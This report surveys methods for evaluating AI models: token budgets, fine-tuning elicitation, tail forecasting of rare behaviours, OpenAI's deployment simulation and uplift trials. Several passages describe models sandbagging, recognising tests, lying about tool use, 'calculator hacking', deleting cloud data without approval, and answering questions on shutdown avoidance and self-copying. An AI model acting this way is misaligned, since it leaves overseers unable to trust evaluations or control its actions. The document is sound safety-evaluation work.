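Beyond some length, starting new runs is a better use of tokens than extending one. If runs differ only by chance, the best of ten should beat a single separate run 10 times out of 11, which corresponds to 400 points on the Elo scale. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) used this as a benchmark for agents given between 100,000 and 100 million tokens. The agents kept improving, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens peaked and then shrank. Once a tenfold increase adds fewer than 400 points, ten new runs are better than one run ten times as long, provided that someone can pick out the best. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* found that performance can fall in very long runs, because the agent can no longer handle the accumulated record.

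### A network attack that takes 30 million tokens

AISI's clearest example of a misleading token budget is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network in which the agent must steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal passwords, move between machines and reverse-engineer programs. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could finish with more tokens.

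Progress can also level off for opposite reasons. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on The Last Ones, a simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off early, apparently because it lacked the necessary skills, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. The other three were still making progress at the token limit. These results are strong evidence that small token budgets can cause testers to miss an ability. Because they come from only one network and five runs per model, they are much weaker evidence of how often models would succeed against real companies.

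A limit on tokens affects long tasks most. AISI studied 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. It found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. The fitted exponent was between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task 60 times as long should need at most about 60 times as many tokens. But AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions, which is a much steeper rise. AISI had not yet published its detailed analysis, so both versions are best treated as rough guides.

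A small token budget also shortens the measured time horizon, because it cuts off the longest tasks first. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the 80% horizon of the most capable models rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Comparing two published horizons therefore requires knowing the budget used to measure each.

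### Training on the task

Fine-tuning can uncover abilities that prompts and longer runs miss. Greenblatt and Roger found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover all the abilities hidden in a password-locked model. Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations, which testers may be unable to write for a model more skilled than they are.

Fine-tuning can raise a score by bringing out an ability the model already had or by teaching it a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* distinguishes the two by training only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Adjusting 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and adjusting between a few thousand and tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold 1,600 bits, as much as 200 letters of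 plain text. That is too little information to contain a new skill, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed.

*Bits That Count* similarly found that a few bits of information from a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. It uses a measure of how much generalisable information a model learns in training, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains in detail. Testers can plot the score against the number of training examples. If the score jumps after a few examples and then levels off, they have probably brought out most of the ability the model already had, and they should assume that anyone able to fine-tune the model can do the same. If the score keeps rising with more data, the training is teaching the model new abilities, and how well it can eventually perform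 depends on how much data and money an attacker has.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most thorough published attempt by a developer to find the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, and trained the model with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. The training improved its biology scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests.

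The cybersecurity results barely changed. The researchers trained the model on 264 practice puzzles, but its gain on harder ones was within the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods added no more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misusing tools, managing time badly and giving up too early, which explains why training on security puzzles helped so little. A general improvement in agents could therefore raise the limit of what they can do in cybersecurity without any new knowledge of hacking.

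### Projecting to budgets nobody has tested

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that safety testing is broken because evaluators typically spend less than $100 on a test, while a state could easily spend $10 million running a model. In his lecture slides (Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*) and the abstract of his talk (Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*), he proposes that evaluators report performance as a curve against compute instead of a single score, and that safety evaluations project the curve to larger budgets. He adds that an ability costing $1 million to use today might cost $100 next year, so expensive tests would also give early warning of abilities that will soon be cheap.

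The following projection is only illustrative. It starts from a hypothetical model in AISI's March study that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. It assumes that a 50-million-token attempt costs $10 and that cost is proportional to tokens. Three curves pass exactly through both points.

| Tokens per attempt | Cost | Straight line on a log scale | S-curve that rises to 100% | S-curve that levels off at 35% |
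|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.40 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 million | $10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 500 million | $100 | 48% | 66% | 35% |
| 5 billion | $1,000 | 66% | 90% | 35% |
| 50 trillion | $10 million | 137% | Almost 100% | 35% |

The straight line gains about 18 points for each tenfold increase and passes 100% at roughly $80,000 per attempt, so it must stop holding before that point. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that such results typically look straight between about 20% and 80% but can't stay straight throughout. A third measurement might not show which curve is right. At 10 million tokens, the straight line and the curve that levels off both predict 17.5%, while the other curve predicts 13%. With 100 attempts, it is hard to tell those two rates apart.

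The average also doesn't show how success is spread across tasks. The $100 in the third row could instead buy ten separate attempts with 50 million tokens each. If the model has a 30% chance on every task, at least one of the ten attempts at a given task will succeed 97% of the time. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten attempts will still solve only 30%. A projection needs the results for each task, not just the overall score.

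Long tasks cause a more basic problem. The completion rate for The Last Ones was zero at both 2 million and 10 million tokens, so a projection from those runs would have predicted zero at every budget. Counting completed steps would give a more informative curve. Brown accepts that the only way to be sure how a model behaves after a month of work is to run it for a month. Developers can't wait indefinitely for a test result, but Brown thinks models will soon be able to "work for weeks or indefinitely", as Palazzolo reports in *Evaluating Models is Getting Even Harder*.

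A curve also depends on how testers produce it. METR (2026) explains that scores taken at intervals during one long run may differ from the scores of separate runs with different limits. An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects to work for a day, so METR recommends telling agents their budget. Brown's proposal is still better than reporting one score at one budget. But projections are more useful for showing that a model might be dangerous than for showing that it is safe, because a curve that looks flat may rise at a budget nobody has tried.

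### Before accepting a claim of inability

Many published results leave out the information a reader would need to judge them. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that report scores on the tests they used, and 69% gave no token limit. A reader can check an evaluation report for the following:

| What the report should give | Signs of weak elicitation |
|---|---|
| The limits on tokens and time, and how many failures reached them | No stated limits, or many runs cut off |
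| Scores at several budgets | A score that is still rising at the largest budget |
| The number of attempts, and how testers chose among them | One attempt at a task where a user could check hundreds |
| The prompts, tools and scaffolds that testers compared | A higher public score for the same model |
| Results after training the model to comply and to do the task | Refusals counted as failures |
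| An account of why attempts failed | Timeouts, misused tools or giving up early |

Counting the runs that hit a limit is one of the easiest ways to check whether a test understates what a model can do. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of circuit design, GLM-5.3 Flash ran out of time in 51 of 120 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. GLM's score is therefore a lower bound on what it could do with more time. If most failed runs end with the model repeating the same wrong answer, as they did on FrontierMath, a larger budget alone will probably help less. A model may also underperform on purpose in tests, which weakens any upper bound based on its failures.

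OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in biology or cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning. The supporting study is strong in several respects, since the researchers removed refusals, trained the model on the tasks, tried several other methods and explained why attempts failed. They also list ways they may have fallen short: their scaffolds were simple, their training data included no real unknown software flaws, and they did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining.

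OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that gpt-oss fell short of the High threshold with the methods and budget OpenAI tried in August 2025. Because the weights are public, anyone can now try methods OpenAI left out, including scaffolds invented since then. The measured score should therefore be far enough below the threshold to leave room for the gains these methods might bring.

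## Estimating rare behaviour across a whole deployment

Elicitation shows the most a model can do, but before release a developer also needs to know how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. Suppose testers run 1,000 independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That could still mean up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses.

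If *n* tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To show that a million uses would produce no more than one failure on average, testers would need to run about three million tests without a failure.

The limit also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the testers wrote 50 scenarios and reworded each one 20 times, the 1,000 tests might give little more information than 50 would, and the limit from 50 is about 6%. If 1% of real requests are in a language the tests left out, and the model fails on a tenth of them, that adds 1,000 failures per million uses. More tests in the other languages will never reveal these failures.

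### Forecasting from near misses

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses 999 times might get a harmful answer on the next try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast behaviour that has not yet appeared. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Their method has six steps:

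1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each of *m* test queries, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful sentence.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find *S*(ψ), the share of test queries that score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line through these ten points, ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer.
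5. For a deployment of *n* queries, find the score that only one query in *n* should reach. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. (The paper prints this formula with the sign of *b* reversed.)
6. Convert the score back to a probability, *Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−ψ(*n*))), which is the forecast for the most dangerous query in the deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, these values tend towards a Gumbel distribution, whose far end is a straight line on these scales. Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason why elicitation probabilities should behave this way, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

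For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 queries is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%. The line through these points halves −ln *p* with each tenfold increase in queries, so the predicted highest probability rises to its square root, which is 10% for 10,000 queries. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming ability used a similar relationship.

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
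|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 32% (forecast) |

If the testers had collected one answer to each of their 1,000 queries, they would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing the behaviour. Over 100,000 queries with one answer each, the behaviour is almost certain to appear at least once. Jones and colleagues call the probability of at least one appearance across a deployment's queries the aggregate risk, and it equals 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

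### How accurate the tail forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested whether Claude models would give out information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit that information. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked them against up to 90,000 others. For aggregate risk, they resampled the queries to simulate deployments of up to 500,000 queries.

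The forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast 90,000. The typical error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and the simpler method produced them 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new one.

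Many of the probabilities were tiny, which makes an error of a factor of 50 less serious. If the true value is one in a trillion, a developer can safely be wrong by that much. In absolute terms, the average error was less than 2 percentage points. But these figures mostly concern the probability of one exact sentence, and a model can give away the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a revealing keyword. When no test query had reached a 50% elicitation probability but some later query did, the method predicted this only 75% of the time.

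The second set of tests concerned misaligned choices. The researchers gave one Claude model about 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as those for a medical or legal assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts for the worst set of instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points, or 14 where no set in the test had made the model more than 50% likely to choose the misaligned answer. Multiple-choice answers may be weak evidence of what an agent does with real tools.

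All of these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. The experiments guaranteed this by splitting one batch of generated queries into a test part and a deployment part, but a real deployment doesn't guarantee it. The line also depends on just ten queries, so another sample could give a quite different forecast, and the published method has no error bars.

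### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A developer with an earlier model already in use can avoid the problem of artificial queries by reusing real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A language model then grades them for 20 known kinds, including hateful content, help with violence and lying about the use of tools. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast for the new model. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

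The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, programmers who use the models through other software, and any conversation with an attached file, so its rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard tests, which consist of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, there were 13 cases where the real rate in a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and the standard tests in 7 (54%). Three of the standard tests' six misses were in the extremism category, where every model had a perfect score and the tests therefore predicted no change. Without those three cases, the standard tests were right in 7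 of 10. The simulation still looks better, but the number of cases is small.

OpenAI publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4. It filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, and new forecasts from an improved simulation on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until April 21, so those rates could not have influenced the forecasts. The table shows some of the forecasts as rates per 100,000 replies.

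| Behaviour | Real rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method did best on the first row, where it correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It did worst on the last row, calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a much closer estimate.

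That simple assumption was generally hard to beat. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on the overall measure that OpenAI had registered. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the categories a developer most needs to know about, but nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical error was modest, with a median factor of 1.5. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated setting and the real one, such as how tools responded. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations in the simulator, the rates still differed from the real ones. They estimate that with a perfect simulator the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging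 because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can foresee how users will change.

However, improving the simulator can make earlier forecasts harder to check. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it had changed the simulation too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. Developers can build up a record of how accurate a forecasting method is only if they keep some version of it fixed from one release to the next.

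### When the model can tell that it is being tested

A model's ability to recognise tests is a separate source of error, which a larger sample does not reduce. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it believes the situation is real and in 0.1% when it suspects a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, testers will on average measure a rate of about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the true rate, however many tests they run.

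Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are by showing records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Most tests were recognisable from their format, for instance because they looked like exam questions or asked for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations the copy mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

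A copy asked to look for signs of a test may notice more than a model busy with a task, so the researchers also searched the working model's written reasoning for thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. They found such thoughts in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the records from two groups of alignment tests. The simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on every measure. In a reply on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant says that tool errors and unexpected file changes also make models suspicious, and that this happens in real use too.

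These figures are for GPT-5.2, and newer models may be harder to measure. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra's text showed much more awareness of being tested than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Less of Astra's reasoning also appears in text, so the true rate of awareness may be higher still. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that this made its results much less informative.

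### Rare events and realistic ones

Tail forecasting can estimate the risk of a behaviour that no test has yet produced, but only for the kind of query that the testers generated. Deployment Simulation uses real requests, but it can count only behaviours that appear in its sample. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations.

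Unfamiliar misbehaviour has to be more common than that before OpenAI can be confident of catching it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations and assumed that the audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a true rate of one in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, and there is only about a 0.5% chance that it would appear fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, but a new kind of misbehaviour could still occur up to 29 times per million replies. In its favour, the audit would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but that is one fairly common behaviour, identified in hindsight.

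Graders' mistakes set another limit. If a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags one reply in 10,000, about ten of every eleven flags will be false.

Williams and colleagues suggest estimating rarer events by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. This helps only when testers know which conversations are risky. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns explosives, and testers replay 100,000 of these and find 20 failures. The failure rate within the group is 0.02%, which adds one failure per five million conversations overall, far below what a plain random sample could detect. But this equals the total risk only if the other 99.9% of conversations are harmless, and 100,000 replays of those without a failure would still be consistent with a rate as high as three per 100,000.

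Tail forecasting could also use real traffic instead of generated queries. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during a deployment and forecasting how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. The forecast would then need to extend only a short way ahead.

### Attackers, long tasks and new uses

Both methods treat queries as independent, but an attacker learns from each answer. In the example above, the most dangerous of 100,000 queries works 32% of the time. An attacker who finds it and sends it ten times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then pass it on to others. Developers test for this separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This test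 measures how well the model resists a given amount of effort, but not how many people will make that effort.

Long agent tasks are difficult to replay because an agent may use tools hundreds of times and change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools, giving it access to the original record, a copy of the code and a store of past tool responses. A judge asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked those aids, the figure was 11.6%. OpenAI reports 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

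This version of the method has had one useful success. It indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring inside OpenAI then showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI reported in the same system card, published by late June 2026, that it had not seen Sol take any action as part of a broader misaligned plan. Two weeks later, Sol was one of the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The simulation replayed only the last step of ordinary coding work by single agents, so it could not have shown what hundreds of agents would do together in a cybersecurity test.

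New uses raise the same difficulty, since old conversations can't show what people will ask of a more capable model. Even without a new model, behaviour drifts as users and settings change. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. They suggest replaying only the most recent traffic, which should reduce the error from gradual drift but would not help with a sudden change, such as a chatbot gaining access to its users' email.

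## From test scores to effects on real work

A developer that knows how often a model will succeed in a test still has to work out what those successes would change in the world. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, METR said it was unclear how the rapid growth in measured ability corresponded to real-world impact. At the time, AI agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

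### What a test leaves out

A model could pass almost every task in a benchmark of software fixes and still be unable to do an engineer's job. Suppose a task is to fix a fault in a shop's website. The model gets a clear description of the fault, all the relevant code and a program that marks the fix right or wrong. An engineer at a real shop may get only a complaint that the checkout feels slow. She has to decide what counts as fast enough, ask a colleague why the code works the way it does, and persuade another team to accept her change. A mistake could stop all sales for an afternoon, and she has no program to check whether she chose the best fix.

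The need for automatic marking affects which tasks get into a test. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR's paper on time horizons lists automatic scoring among five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. Developers also find reinforcement learning easier to apply when a program can check the answer, as Newsroom America notes. Models therefore get the most practice at work that is easiest to test, so their scores probably overstate their ability at other work.

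Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* asks why people still wrote their own emails when models had time horizons of about an hour, longer than most emails take. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, gives one answer, which is that the horizon can vary by many orders of magnitude between kinds of task. A horizon measured on software is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform on tasks of the same length in an office or a laboratory.

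It is also hard to tell how much a higher score matters. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much, because a small rise in score might reflect a huge gain in capability or almost none. To find out how large an effect is, researchers have to measure it directly.

### How an uplift trial works

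An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the best alternative. Researchers randomly divide participants into groups, called arms, and give only one arm the AI system. They then compare how many people in each arm reach an endpoint, a result defined in advance. The other arm needs a realistic alternative, usually the internet, because otherwise the measured uplift would include the benefit of facts that anyone could look up.

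*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, gave them all four hours of training in how to use language models, and then assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

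The participants attempted five tasks that together represent reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The assessors did not know which arm each sample came from.

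Four of the people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of those without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the rate with them could plausibly be from 1.6% to 17%.

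A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet arm and 40.4% of the language-model arm would complete the sequence, which would have given the trial about a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, equivalent to a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

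Subject experts and superforecasters had also predicted much higher success rates, of 12% without language models and 27% with them. Superforecasters have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, but here they overestimated success rates, which suggests that forecasting models' test scores is a separate problem from forecasting their effects on real work.

### Where the language models helped

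The results for individual tasks were more favourable to the models. In the language-model arm, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet arm, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than its statistical significance suggests, because it excludes people who dropped out and is one of several comparisons, any of which could show a difference by chance.

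Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. This is best treated as a rough estimate, because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, when they saw how few people had finished. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that the models helped people get started and make progress even when they did not finish.

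The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for assembling DNA, errors that a novice may not recognise. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching than by reading. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In the language-model arm, 40% never gave a model a picture of their work.

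### What the trial can say about later models

The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The results appeared six months after the trial ended, when newer models were available. How well the results apply to later models depends on what held the participants back. A better model may stop suggesting wrong DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention a specialised system, Biomni Lab, that already makes fewer such errors. A lack of manual skill may be a more lasting obstacle, although a model that could watch participants work and correct their mistakes might reduce it too.

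The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that models from mid-2025 gave unaided novices only modest help over eight weeks. It is much weaker evidence about novices using 2026 models, and it provides no direct evidence about trained biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do, or the effect of adding better tools.

The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. The researchers provided a working laboratory and all the materials, simplified some tasks, and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a single project. Adding these obstacles would lower success in both arms, but it could raise or lower the uplift, depending on how much a model helps people overcome them.

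### Skilled workers and the cost of checking

AI tools can also slow down skilled workers. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In the workshop *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, METR researcher Becker (2025) discusses such unreliable self-reports, how familiar the developers were with the AI tool, and the difficulty of studying experts in mature software projects.

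Whether an unreliable agent saves time depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes, and an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time. If she can check the result in 15 minutes and does the task herself when the agent fails, she spends an average of 15 + 0.54 × 60 ≈ 47 minutes. If checking takes 40 minutes, she spends an average of about 72 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished but still need substantial correction, which makes checking slower.

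The 2025 result is now old. METR reported new data in February 2026 that suggested a speed-up, but many developers had become unwilling to do some tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but much less reliable. Infobae reports that in informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

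### Agents given an open research question

Programs can't grade some kinds of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on such research with what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the central question from an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

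They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power and access to the web. They did all the engineering without human help, but made little progress on the research questions. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They proposed ideas similar to those of the original researchers, but dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the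 same problems.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But the automated reviewers raised many of the same criticisms and never recommended acceptance either, across dozens of rounds, so bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. The study's larger weakness is that it covers only two papers. It also has no human comparison, and a person given six days might have failed as well.

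Blind peer review would avoid the reviewers' bias but would be easier to game. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of ten gets in is 65%.

### The dispute over horizons for real work

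*The Real World vs the Graphs* (Naam, November 2026) compared benchmark time horizons with success rates that OpenAI and Google had published for agents working inside the companies. Naam estimated from these rates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He calculated that the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap was growing.

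These ratios imply benchmark horizons of about nine hours and six hours, which are extrapolated by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. The longest measured 80% horizon that Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is still 15 times his figure for OpenAI.

The success rates in OpenAI's November update allow a rough check. The last two rows of the table below come from fitting an S-curve through each month's two success rates, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

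| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's estimate, although the close agreement is partly luck. The gap is also large at 50% success. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a November report in which METR found that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon, the kind METR usually reports, it is about 18 times the figure for OpenAI's own work.

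The evidence that AI is improving much more slowly on real work is weaker. Faisal reports that METR's horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In the table, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, which is not much slower, while the 80% horizon doubles about every 19 months. But the 80% figure is very sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's October success rate on the shorter tasks had been 50% instead of 46%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes and its doubling time less than five months. Naam used a longer series of OpenAI's data, which should be more reliable than two points, but any estimate of how fast an 80% horizon is growing needs good data on short tasks.

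### Replies to the argument

Part of the gap comes from how people measure the time a human needs for a task. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, while an expert who already knows the project may finish much faster. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. If it accounted for the full factor of ten, the remaining gap at OpenAI would be about threefold, or less than two doublings.

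The mix of tasks can also change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, notes OpenAI's warning that its staff may have given agents different work as models improved. The success rates would understate the improvement if staff handed over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned to avoid the tasks at which agents fail.

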